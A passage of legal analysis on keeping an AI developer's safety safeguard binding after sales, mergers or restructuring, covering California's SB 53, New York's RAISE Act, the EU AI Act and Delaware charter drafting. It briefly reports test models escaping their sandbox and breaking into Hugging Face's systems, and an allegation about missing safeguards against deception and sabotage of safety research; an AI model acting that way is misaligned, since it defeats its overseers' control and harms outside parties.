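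B can reply that the definition of a frontier developer also requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. B itself used only 5% of that amount, and A used the rest. B's reading fits the words better, because the Attorney General's reading leaves "the person has used" with almost no effect. B's reading would also exempt every small firm that adjusts a large model, which fits the legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies. But if B used 1.2 × 10^26 operations of its own on further training, it would be a frontier developer on either reading. A serious competitor that hired A's research team would probably reach that level with this model or the next.

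B might still escape the main duties for a while, because the revenue test for large developers uses the previous calendar year. Suppose B is a start-up with no affiliates and no revenue in 2026. It buys A's weights in January 2027 and earns $5 billion that year. Even if B's further training makes it a frontier developer at once, it does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. Until then, it has no duty to publish a framework, and the act's civil penalties do not apply to it.

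C cannot use that gap. C becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model and intends to pass the computing threshold. It has no revenue yet, but A's $10 billion counts because the same owners control both companies, so C is a large frontier developer from its first day. This is the one place where SB 53 defeats a restructuring. Even so, C can write a new framework that leaves out the safeguard, and A can keep complying with its own.

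More aggressively, the owners could set up two companies, have one train a model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations, and have the other continue training it with the same number. The finished model would pass the threshold, but neither company would have used enough computing power by itself. A court might well disregard the split, especially given the instruction to interpret the act liberally, but it would have no anti-avoidance rule to apply.

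Moving to another state would help the owners less. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that SB 53 is not expressly limited to developers based in California, so it may apply to companies elsewhere.

If A merged into D, D would take on any penalties A already owed, under the merger rules described earlier. If D bought A through a reverse triangular merger, A would remain a large frontier developer with its framework intact. Directors chosen by D could then rewrite the framework and publish their reasons within 30 days.

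The sale itself might trigger a disclosure. A developer has to publish a report on a new frontier model before or when it first deploys the model, and a large developer's report has to include summaries of its risk assessments. The act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, which seems to cover selling the weights. If A sold an unreleased model to B, A would then have to publish the report no later than the sale. But the definition excludes making a model available mainly so that the third party can develop or evaluate it. If B was buying an unfinished model to finish it, A could probably sell it without a report.

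### Two documents for each developer

Anthropic and OpenAI each write a document for regulators that is separate from their voluntary policy and contains different commitments.

Anthropic published its *Frontier Compliance Framework* shortly before SB 53 took effect. It announced that this document would serve as its framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". The compliance framework describes how Anthropic assesses risks from cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, and how it protects its model weights. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' commitments, considers it much weaker than the policy. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher set out the group's objection that the framework defines levels of risk without attaching binding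 safeguards to them. She predicted that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance, because Anthropic had designed the document to be easy to pass.

That is an advocate's description, and a company could have an honest reason to keep the documents separate, such as wanting to try a stricter practice without risking a penalty if it fails. But the commitments that would interest a buyer most, such as Anthropic's remaining promises about delaying development, are in the voluntary policy. Anyone relying on the compliance framework should also check which legal entity it names, since "Anthropic" might mean one company or the whole group.

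Because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with SB 53, a sister company that trained the next model would need to be named there too, or to publish a framework of its own. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, compared this document with the older Preparedness Framework and found several commitments missing:

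- OpenAI's undertaking to stop further development when a model reaches the Critical level
- its undertaking to work with outside evaluators, which became a statement that it "may solicit and obtain input" from them
- the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient
- coverage of models that OpenAI uses only internally, most of which the new document leaves out

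In the new document, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, and it would have to follow that commitment or amend it. However, OpenAI decides what is acceptable through a "holistic judgment". Its legal department oversees amendments, and material ones go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "for oversight", but the committee is not required to approve them.

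The Attorney General could challenge the division between the two documents. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, not as whichever document the developer labels a framework, and both the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework seem to meet that definition. The argument is stronger against OpenAI, which writes that its two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs deployment. A court might decide that this reference makes the appendix part of the binding framework.

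The developers would reply that the act requires "a" framework, that they have clearly identified which one, and that punishing them for publishing a second document would discourage anyone from promising more than the minimum. A court could easily accept that. A drafter can avoid the argument by putting the successor clause in the compliance document, or by having that document state that the clause is part of it.

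### The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 arose before OpenAI had two documents. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that this rating required safeguards against the model behaving deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. The group argued that SB 53 required OpenAI to follow its framework, so the release broke the law.

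OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the framework required the extra safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability but had no definitive way to measure it, so it relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment.

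Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. Gallagher reports that two other outside commentators agreed with him. She also points out that OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", then acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The critics seem to be right about the wording. If a company has to explain, on the day it releases a model, what it meant by its rule, the published wording was probably unclear.

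The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September, Not For Private Gain still described the violation only as something "some have claimed". Only the Attorney General, not a private group, can take the dispute to court for a penalty.

The case would have tested who interprets a framework once a statute requires compliance. Under a voluntary policy, A can decide that "affiliates" never meant companies like C and nobody can overrule it, but under SB 53 a judge could. The act's good-faith exception applies only to false statements, so a developer that honestly misread its own framework and failed to follow it would still have violated the act, though a court might reduce the penalty.

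The critics would find it harder to win the same dispute again under the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It describes three tiers of hacking ability but does not attach a specific set of safeguards to each, so they would have less text to quote.

A more serious incident that summer fell outside SB 53's reporting rules. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers have to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and that the act excludes deceptive behaviour that a developer provokes in a safety test. In August, a group of state attorneys general warned OpenAI in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*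 (2026) that it might have broken other state and federal laws, among them older ones on consumer protection and data privacy.

### New York's rule on transferred models

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, once had something close to a successor clause. Under the version the legislature passed in June 2025, a buyer became the "large developer" and took on the act's duties if it received all the intellectual property rights in a frontier model and the seller kept none. B would have had to write a safety protocol even if it never trained anything. But A could have avoided this result by keeping a minor licence for itself. The rule also would not have covered Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection, which licensed its models rather than selling them.

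In 2026 the legislature replaced that text with one modelled on SB 53. The final wording, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It removes the rule that the buyer becomes the developer and requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. They must renew the statement every two years or "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred". The statement names the developer, its main owners and contacts for officials.

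This informs the state of a sale, which SB 53 does not. But it does not require B to follow A's framework, or any framework if B only runs the weights. The act authorises a penalty of $1,000 a day against "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure, and an official might try to apply that to B. B would argue that only large frontier developers have a duty to file, and that the act never defines a "large frontier model". If B lost, it would pay $365,000 a year, which is less than 1/800 of the cost of the safeguard.

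The New York act is better suited to catching the owners who divide a training run between two companies, because it defines "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". The state could argue that the two companies are a single person that used 1.8 × 10^26 operations, well over the threshold. It might be able to make the same argument against A and C if they had planned together to move training out of A to escape A's framework.

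New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster notes that the original figures were $10 million and $30 million. The act expressly rules out private lawsuits for violations, so the hospital's argument under California law would be harder to make in New York. The act does give a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules. That office could require a developer to report a planned sale in more detail, but it might not be able to extend the act to buyers the legislature left out.

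Illinois has passed a similar law, which Ziosi and colleagues describe in *Trust but Verify* (2026) as modeled on SB 53. They say the approach trusts companies to design their own safety practices while giving the government the means to check them, and they see its main purpose as producing evidence for later laws. A's ability to amend its framework does not defeat that purpose, since the state learns something from each amendment, but SB 53 is still a poor substitute for a successor clause.

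### SB 1047's rule on corporate structure

California came closer to an anti-avoidance rule in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if the companies had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit or avoid liability, and if that structure would frustrate an order or the recovery of penalties or damages under the bill.

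The rule would have worked well against an empty shell. Suppose A's owners had C train and release a dangerous model but gave it no assets to pay a penalty when the state sued. A court could have made A pay. If C could afford any penalty, however, the structure would not have frustrated recovery, and the court would have had no reason to look beyond C. The rule also dealt with who pays for a violation, so it would not have made C adopt the safeguards in A's policy. It could not have reached B, which is not an affiliate.

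SB 1047 would also have imposed larger penalties. The maximum for the most serious violations would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. If A had spent $1 billion on that computing power, its first penalty could have reached $100 million.

Newsom vetoed the bill for reasons other than its affiliate rule. In the part of his veto message that KQED quotes, he objected that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". A legislator who wanted to add an anti-avoidance rule to SB 53 could reuse the affiliate rule's wording without raising that objection again. To deal with C, they would have to change the test from whether the structure frustrates payment to whether it avoids a commitment.

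### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning a company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the European market under its own name. C would be a provider if it released its model in Europe. B's position is less certain if it only buys the weights, because it would be selling the model under its own name without having developed it.

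The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. B would need about 1.7 × 10^26 operations to pass that threshold with A's model, about 33 times as many as the fine-tuning in the example uses. The guidelines are clearer than SB 53, but neither covers light fine-tuning.

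The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories commit to writing a safety framework, following it and telling the EU's AI Office when they change it. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of that framework. Because the underlying duties come from the Act, a company cannot escape them by declining to sign the code or by deleting a commitment from its framework.

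That makes European law harder to avoid by amendment than SB 53. If A deleted the safeguard, it would still have to show the Commission that it was managing the risk adequately. The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. A's maximum fine is $300 million, the same amount it would save by deleting the safeguard. A company that saw a one-in-ten chance of the full fine would still skip the safeguard, because the expected fine would be only $30 million. But the Commission can also require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which could cost A more than the fine.

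The duty requires protection against the risk, so B, C or D might satisfy the Commission with a different and cheaper safeguard, even if A's policy had promised to keep the original one. A hospital that wants the original safeguard would still need a contract.

### Changes in California and the threat of federal preemption

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Newsom has since signed two related bills, one on independent organisations that verify AI systems and one creating a register of AI auditors. In November his administration recommended that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).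 The legislature would have to enact these recommendations. State-set standards for all AI companies could apply to B without any successor clause, if legislators wrote the definition broadly enough.

Updating SB 53's definitions would be a smaller change and might achieve much of this. The act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Anyone worried about sales of weights could ask the department to recommend including companies that acquire or operate a frontier model, as New York's legislature once did. The act may have been amended, so anyone relying on its definitions would need to check the current text first.

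Congress could remove these state duties, because federal law overrides (preempts) conflicting state law. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If A agreed to supply a federal agency with a model on terms that ruled out the safeguard, A could not comply with both the contract and SB 53, and the contract would prevail.

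In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order does not cancel any state law. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* advised companies to assume that the California and New York requirements remained fully in effect, because a challenge would need further action by agencies or courts. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws, including laws regulating AI development. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that states have kept passing AI laws anyway, and The Next Web reported in August that Congress was deadlocked. In November California was still implementing SB 53 and planning to extend it.

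A federal law might replace SB 53 with something stricter. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, has called for national safety standards and expects Congress to act in early 2027. But if Congress preempted the state laws without replacing them, A would no longer have a state-law duty to follow its framework. Its successor clause would then be as weak in the compliance document as in the voluntary policy, unless A had also made the commitment to someone who could enforce it.

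## Putting the clause in the corporate charter

Even without legislation, Company A can limit its freedom to abandon the clause by putting it in its charter, which its shareholders could then enforce. This section assumes that A is a Delaware corporation, as Anthropic is and as OpenAI's main business is.

### How a charter provision binds a company

Section 102(b)(1) of the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter lets a charter include any provision for managing the company's business or limiting the powers of the company, its directors or its shareholders, unless the provision is contrary to state law. A's charter could therefore bar A from transferring model weights to a buyer that has not agreed to keep a safeguard. Open Casebook, an online law textbook, describes the charter as contractual because the first shareholders can negotiate its terms and later ones buy their shares on the terms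 already in place. Unlike an employee or customer relying on the safety policy, a shareholder would not have to prove that A's promise was an offer.

If A's directors were about to break the rule, a shareholder could ask the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, to stop them. The shareholder would have to act quickly, because a court can block a sale that has not yet happened but is much less likely to undo one after B has copied the files. Under section 124 of the Delaware Code, a transfer is not invalid just because the company lacked the power to make it. After a sale, the shareholder could still sue A's directors on the company's behalf, but if A made a profit, it may have no loss for them to repay.

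### Who can change the charter

A corporate charter is harder to change than a safety policy. Under section 242 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, most charter amendments require a board resolution and then approval by a majority of the outstanding voting shares. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI needs a shareholder vote to change its safety policy.

How much harder this makes it to delete the clause depends on who owns the shares. Suppose A's founders run the company and hold 60% of the votes. Delaware law lets shareholders approve an amendment by written consent, without a meeting, unless the charter forbids it. The founders could still delete the clause one day and sell the weights the next. A company with publicly traded shares would usually need several weeks, because it has to notify its shareholders first.

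A could require an 80% vote to change the clause. Under section 242(b)(4), lowering that requirement would also take an 80% vote, so the founders could not first reduce it to a bare majority. The founders would have to win over investors holding half of the remaining shares. But the safeguard costs the company $300 million, so those investors may want to drop it as much as the founders do.

A better guardian would be someone who gains nothing from dropping the safeguard. A can create a separate one-share class that pays no dividends, issue the share to an independent trust, and give the trust a consent right over transfers and amendments. Companies have issued special shares to people other than ordinary investors before. Open Casebook describes one that gave its unions a special class of stock in the mid-1990s in exchange for lower pay.

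State law gives such a class some protection automatically. Under section 242(b)(2), a class votes separately on any amendment that would adversely change its "powers, preferences, or special rights". The Delaware Supreme Court interpreted this narrowly in 2024, in a case involving Fox and Snap. Both companies had amended their charters to shield officers from some lawsuits, and holders of non-voting shares argued that losing the right to bring those lawsuits entitled them to a separate vote. The court disagreed because that right was not specific to their class. If A wrote its safeguard as a general rule for the company, the trust might likewise have no separate vote on deleting it. A should therefore make the veto over the safeguard one of the special share's own powers.

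### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose charters name a public benefit they intend to promote. In its registration statement, Anthropic gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Under section 365, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. This duty is easy to satisfy. A director who makes an informed and disinterested decision complies unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" of it. Owning shares in the company does not by itself create a conflict of interest. A's directors could commission a study of the safeguard, discuss it for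 an afternoon and decide that $300 million was too much to pay.

Under Section 365(b), directors owe no duty to people on account of their interest in the public benefit. Anthropic's stated purpose is to benefit humanity, but a member of the public who thinks the company has neglected that purpose cannot sue its directors for breach of duty on that basis.

Only shareholders can bring a claim, and section 367 requires them to own together at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. If A were worth $100 billion, the minimum would be $2 billion before listing and $2 million afterwards. After listing, forty people with $50,000 of shares each could bring a case. People who buy shares after a bad decision may be unable to sue over it, because the rules for suing on a company's behalf generally require the claimant to have owned shares when the decision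 was made.

The minimum holding applies only to claims about the balancing duty, so a shareholder who sues because A has broken a specific charter rule on transferring weights should be able to do so with a single share. A specific rule would also leave the directors less room to argue that they had weighed the competing interests and decided against the safeguard.

Public benefit status is no harder to change than most of the charter. Delaware required a two-thirds vote to end it until 2020. Ending it now takes a board resolution and a majority of the outstanding voting shares, unless the charter requires more. A's founders, with 60%, could now approve the change without any investor's support, which they would have needed before 2020.

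### Avoiding a charter protection by merger

Even a class with a veto over amendments can lose its protection in a merger. Delaware's corporation law regulates amendments and mergers separately, and a company that follows the merger rules does not normally have to follow the amendment rules, even if the merger has the same effect as an amendment.

*Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989) is an example of this. Through a subsidiary, Chris-Craft Industries owned preferred shares in Warner, which was merging with Time. Warner's charter required a two-thirds vote of those shares for any amendment that would adversely affect them. In the final step of the deal, a Time subsidiary would merge into Warner, and Chris-Craft's shares would become preferred shares in Time. The Court of Chancery held that Chris-Craft had no separate vote. Even if the new shares were worse, the harm came from converting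 the old ones in the merger, not from amending Warner's charter. The charter's wording was also close to section 242(b)(2), which does not apply to mergers.

The company's plan in *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998) was more blatant. Avatex created a subsidiary and proposed to merge into it. The subsidiary would then take the name Avatex, and the preferred shares would become common shares. The charter required the consent of two-thirds of one class of preferred shares for any harmful "amendment, alteration or repeal, whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Avatex relied on *Warner*, but the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that the class could vote. It reasoned that the merger would eliminate the old charter, including the protections for preferred shares, and that the words about mergers had to have some effect. Another class of Avatex preferred shares had a protection without those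 words, and the court wrote that such wording gave no separate vote in a merger.

Investors continued to leave out the phrase. Benchmark, a venture capital firm, held preferred shares in Juniper Financial, a credit card company that needed more money. Juniper planned to merge a new subsidiary into itself and use the merger to rewrite its charter, ranking Benchmark's shares below those of a new investor. Benchmark had a veto over changes that would materially harm its rights, but the provision did not mention mergers. In *Benchmark v. Vague* (2002), the Court of Chancery refused to stop the deal. The judge accepted that the result defeated the apparent purpose of the veto, but noted that earlier decisions had set out the wording drafters needed for protection from mergers.

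Courts can let a company do through an empty subsidiary what it promised not to do directly. This may seem unfair, but judges start from the assumption that all shares have the same rights, and Delaware law requires a company to state any special rights in its charter. Other investors and potential buyers read the charter to find out whose consent they need. If courts inferred vetoes from a provision's general purpose, a small class could block a deal that everyone else had reasonably thought the majority could approve. Reading charters strictly makes sense for venture capital firms, which can afford good lawyers, but the same rule will apply just as strictly to a charity that accepts a poorly worded safety veto.

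A drafter should now add "conversion" to the list. In a conversion, a company becomes another kind of entity or moves its incorporation to another state, which replaces its charter without a merger.

### OpenAI's mission rule and the foundation's veto

OpenAI's charter contains a stronger duty than the one to balance interests. On safety and security issues, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement under which the state did not oppose OpenAI's restructuring, describes this charter provision.

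If A's charter had the same provision, its directors could not drop the safeguard to save $300 million. They could still drop it if they believed that releasing the model sooner served the mission, perhaps because a less careful competitor was about to take the lead. Anthropic gave a similar reason for weakening its commitment to pause.

A shareholder might also challenge the provision on the grounds that section 365 requires directors to balance three interests and a charter cannot contradict state law. OpenAI would answer that section 141(a) allows a charter to depart from the usual rules on the board's authority. That argument is reasonable, but a company copying the provision should not treat the question as settled.

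The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the business through a special class of stock, Class N. The Foundation alone appoints the directors, and it can remove them. The business also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or make "any sale of material assets" of the company and its subsidiaries taken as a whole. This requirement would probably cover a sale of the weights of OpenAI's best model, even if a subsidiary held them. A non-exclusive licence like the one Inflection gave Microsoft is less clearly a sale.

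The foundation's veto over changes that disproportionately harm the rights of Class N includes the phrase "by way of merger or otherwise", which is missing from the veto over changes to the mission as the memorandum quotes it. After *Benchmark*, someone might argue that OpenAI could therefore change the mission by merging with an empty subsidiary. The gap matters little as long as the foundation appoints the directors who would have to propose the merger, but a drafter should not copy it. The memorandum's list of vetoes also does not expressly mention the safety provision, so anyone relying on that provision should check what vote the charter requires to remove it.

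The public has a representative at OpenAI that it lacks at an ordinary public benefit corporation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's Attorney General represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in the foundation's case means all of humanity. If the foundation's directors betrayed its mission, the Attorney General could take them to court. Section 363 prevents a nonprofit like the foundation from merging with a public benefit corporation, so OpenAI could not escape this oversight through such a merger.

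The foundation still has financial reasons to approve a profitable deal. It owns 26% of the business, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), and many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board, which reduces the conflict.

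### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic divides control between two special shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the only Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the only Class F share, which has 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. Neither share has economic rights.

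The founders' control could end before the trust's does. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the founders' Class F share disappears once the company has had fewer than three founders remaining for 90 days, while the trust's Class T share has no expiry date. If most of the founders cannot agree on a vote, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public's Class A shares.

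If Anthropic added a successor clause to its charter with no special protection, removing it under the ordinary rule would take a majority of the board and a majority of shareholder votes. With all seven directors voting, the three the trust did not choose would need support from at least one of the other four. The founders could then approve the change with their 50.1%, and public shareholders could not stop them. Removing the clause would still be harder than amending the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the board can do without a shareholder vote.

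Before Anthropic went public in November 2026, its charter had a provision resembling a successor clause. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, found that Anthropic had to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model or before a majority of its shares changed hands. The trust could not veto the transfer, but advance notice would give it time to press its directors to stop the deal, or to replace them. To turn this provision into a successor clause, a drafter would need to add a consent right and a condition that the buyer agree to the safeguards.

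The trust's own security depends on several documents. The charter that loops read allowed Anthropic to convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several other classes agreed. But AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* noted that Anthropic had earlier described "failsafe" provisions under which enough shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Fortune (2026) also reported, before the listing, that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. These accounts are compatible if the power to end it was in the trust agreement, as loops suspected, but that agreement was not public in early October.

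Mowshowitz concluded from the registration statement that, after the listing, the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters. Stokel-Walker describes the structure as very hard to change because changing it takes substantial agreement among several groups. Both accounts can be right, but the founders and employees all work on Anthropic's products and may have similar views about delaying one. Someone relying on the trust should read the charter and trust agreement together to find out what votes are needed to change each and whether those requirements also apply to a merger.

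The trust also has less influence over individual safety decisions than its board seats might imply. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the registration statement, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a law academic, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that the board, rather than management, decide whether to release a dangerous model.

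### xAI's public benefit status

xAI started in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, that state's version of the same form. In August 2025, CNBC reported from state records that xAI had ended this status by May 2024. It had made no announcement, and a lawyer for Musk was still calling it a public benefit corporation in a court filing a year later. A charter is a public document, but that does not help if nobody checks it. A veto holder should have a right to advance notice so that it does not have to search state records.

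Keeping the status might not have helped for long. In the second step of the 2026 SpaceX deal, X.AI Holdings Corp. merged into a limited liability company owned by SpaceX, which ended the corporation and its charter. A limited liability company has an operating agreement instead, and a sole owner can usually rewrite it at any time.

### A charter clause for Company A

A could create a single Class S share, issue it to an independent trust and add this article to its charter:

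1. The corporation shall not sell, license, copy or otherwise transfer the weights of a Covered Model to anyone, including an affiliate, unless the recipient has first signed an agreement to maintain the Safeguard and to impose the same condition on later recipients. The agreement must give the holder of the Class S share the right to enforce it.
2. The corporation shall not allow any company it controls to train or hold a Covered Model until that company has adopted this article in its own charter or equivalent document.
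3. Without the written consent of the holder of the Class S share, the corporation shall not merge, consolidate or convert. Nor shall it amend, alter or repeal this article or the powers of the Class S share, whether by merger, consolidation, conversion or otherwise.
4. The corporation shall give the holder of the Class S share 60 days' notice of any transfer under paragraph 1 and any action under paragraph 3.
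5. "Covered Model" means any model that the corporation or a company it controls trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. "Safeguard" means the measure described in the corporation's safety policy of January 1, 2027, or a replacement that the holder of the Class S share has approved in writing.

Paragraph 5 relies on section 102(d), which lets most charter provisions depend on outside facts, including a decision by a named person, if the charter clearly explains how those facts affect the provision. The paragraph gives the policy's date because, if it referred to the policy "as amended from time to time", A could remove the article's requirements by editing a web page.

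The article's main strength is that it is hard to delete, because A's board and founders can no longer remove it without the trust's agreement. If the trust sued, a judge would decide what "affiliate" means.

When B offers to buy the weights, A has to tell the trust and get B to sign an agreement. If A tries to sell without that signature, the trust has 60 days to go to court. A's charter does not bind B, so B's only obligations are those in the agreement it signs. If A sells secretly and B copies the files, the trust may have no effective remedy against B. The article also does not prevent B from hiring A's researchers and having them train a similar model from scratch.

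The ordinary rules would have given shareholders little protection against this sale. Delaware requires shareholders to approve a sale of all or substantially all of a company's assets, but A could sell a copy of its weights and keep running the original. The word "copy" in paragraph 1 covers that case.

The veto is essential if A merges into D. A contractual obligation would pass to D by statute, but A's charter would disappear and D's would govern the combined company. The trust therefore has to bargain before the merger, for example by consenting only if D puts the same article in its own charter. In a reverse triangular merger A survives, but the merger agreement can rewrite its charter, as Juniper's did. The phrase in paragraph 3 prevents D from rewriting the charter this way without the trust's consent. D could also buy A's shares from its shareholders. A's charter would stay in force,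 but D could train future models in a different subsidiary.

C remains the hardest case because it belongs to A's owners, not to A. Paragraph 2 requires A to make its subsidiaries adopt the article, but A's charter governs neither C nor what the owners do with their other companies. The trust could stop A from transferring its existing weights to C, but it could not stop C from renting computers that A no longer uses and training a new model. To close this gap, a common parent company would have to put the article in its own charter and apply it to every company it controls. If A's owners are individuals, they would have to sign a contract.

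### What the charter clause costs

A's board and the holders of a majority of its voting shares must approve the article. Investors may already have vetoes over new classes of stock, and they will want to know what the trust could block. Suppose they value A at $100 billion but would pay 1% less for a company that cannot merge without the trust's consent. The article would then reduce A's value by $1 billion, more than three times the cost of the safeguard. A could reduce the discount by limiting the veto to mergers with buyers that refuse to adopt the article.

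Investors accept weak voting rights when they like a company's prospects. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic told buyers of its Class A shares that they generally could not affect the outcome of any vote, and it still completed its public offering. But investors who accept weak votes are mostly giving up control to founders, who usually gain from a higher share price too. A trust with no financial interest might turn down an offer that every other shareholder wants to accept. According to a commentator quoted in Fortune (2026), it would not be surprising for OpenAI to ask to modify its 2025 commitments if its structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation.

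A charter is also a poor place for technical detail. If Anthropic's charter had contained the full text of its Responsible Scaling Policy, each of the policy's many revisions would have needed a shareholder vote, and an obsolete test might have stayed in force while the company arranged one. A's article avoids this by letting the trust approve a replacement safeguard, but the trust then needs people who can judge whether the replacement is as good. Without such people, it will either approve whatever A's engineers recommend or refuse useful changes.

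Every unclear term could lead to a lawsuit. A cloud provider that hosts A's model has a copy of the weights, so A would have to get the provider's signature or ask a court whether hosting counts as a transfer. Buyers' lawyers will raise the same questions before a sale, when a delay of a few months could cost more than the legal fees.

The article also depends heavily on whoever holds the Class S share. Frazier called the selection of Anthropic's trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Vacancies can matter as much as character. In early October 2026 the trust had filled only three of its four board seats, which left the board with six directors. loops found that the chief executive could generally break a tie.

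A guardian with clear legal powers may also fail to make its decision last. OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss Sam Altman and did so in November 2023. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. A trust that blocked a $2 billion sale could expect similar pressure from A's staff, many of whom would own shares. A should therefore give the trust a budget for lawyers and technical advisers that the board cannot cut, and let the trustees choose their own replacements.

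## Putting the clause in a contract

Even a well-funded trust cannot enforce A's charter against B, C or A's owners, but a contract binds all of them if they sign it. So A has to choose a counterparty that will enforce the contract.

### Choosing a counterparty

The counterparty has to give A consideration for the promise. It should also want to enforce the promise, and be hard to buy off.

| Counterparty | What it gives A | Why it might enforce | Why it might waive |
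|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | Money for shares | An accident could destroy its investment | It shares in the $300 million A saves |
| Major customer | Fees | It relies on the safeguard in its own work | A offers it a discount |
| Cloud supplier | Computing power | It fears blame for harm done on its machines | It earns more if A trains and sells sooner |
| Independent trust | A small payment, or a service such as reviewing tests | Enforcing the clause is its purpose | It runs short of money or gives in to pressure |
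| Employees | Work | Some joined because of the policy | They own shares or fear for their jobs |
| Other developers | The same promise in return | They don't want A to get ahead | They want to drop the safeguard too |

An investor is a poor choice of counterparty because it profits from a waiver. A single customer is cheap to buy off. The hospital that pays A $1.2 million a year might waive the clause in exchange for a year's free service, which would cost A 0.4% of what it saves from the waiver. If 250 hospitals each held a separate right to enforce the clause, the same offer to all of them would cost $300 million, and any one of them could still refuse.

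A cloud supplier can enforce the clause without going to court, by cutting off A's access to its computers. But it would lose a large customer, and it can't cut off B if B runs the weights elsewhere. Employees are likely to notice a breach early, but they may leave, and A can offer them a pay rise on condition that they waive their right to enforce the clause.

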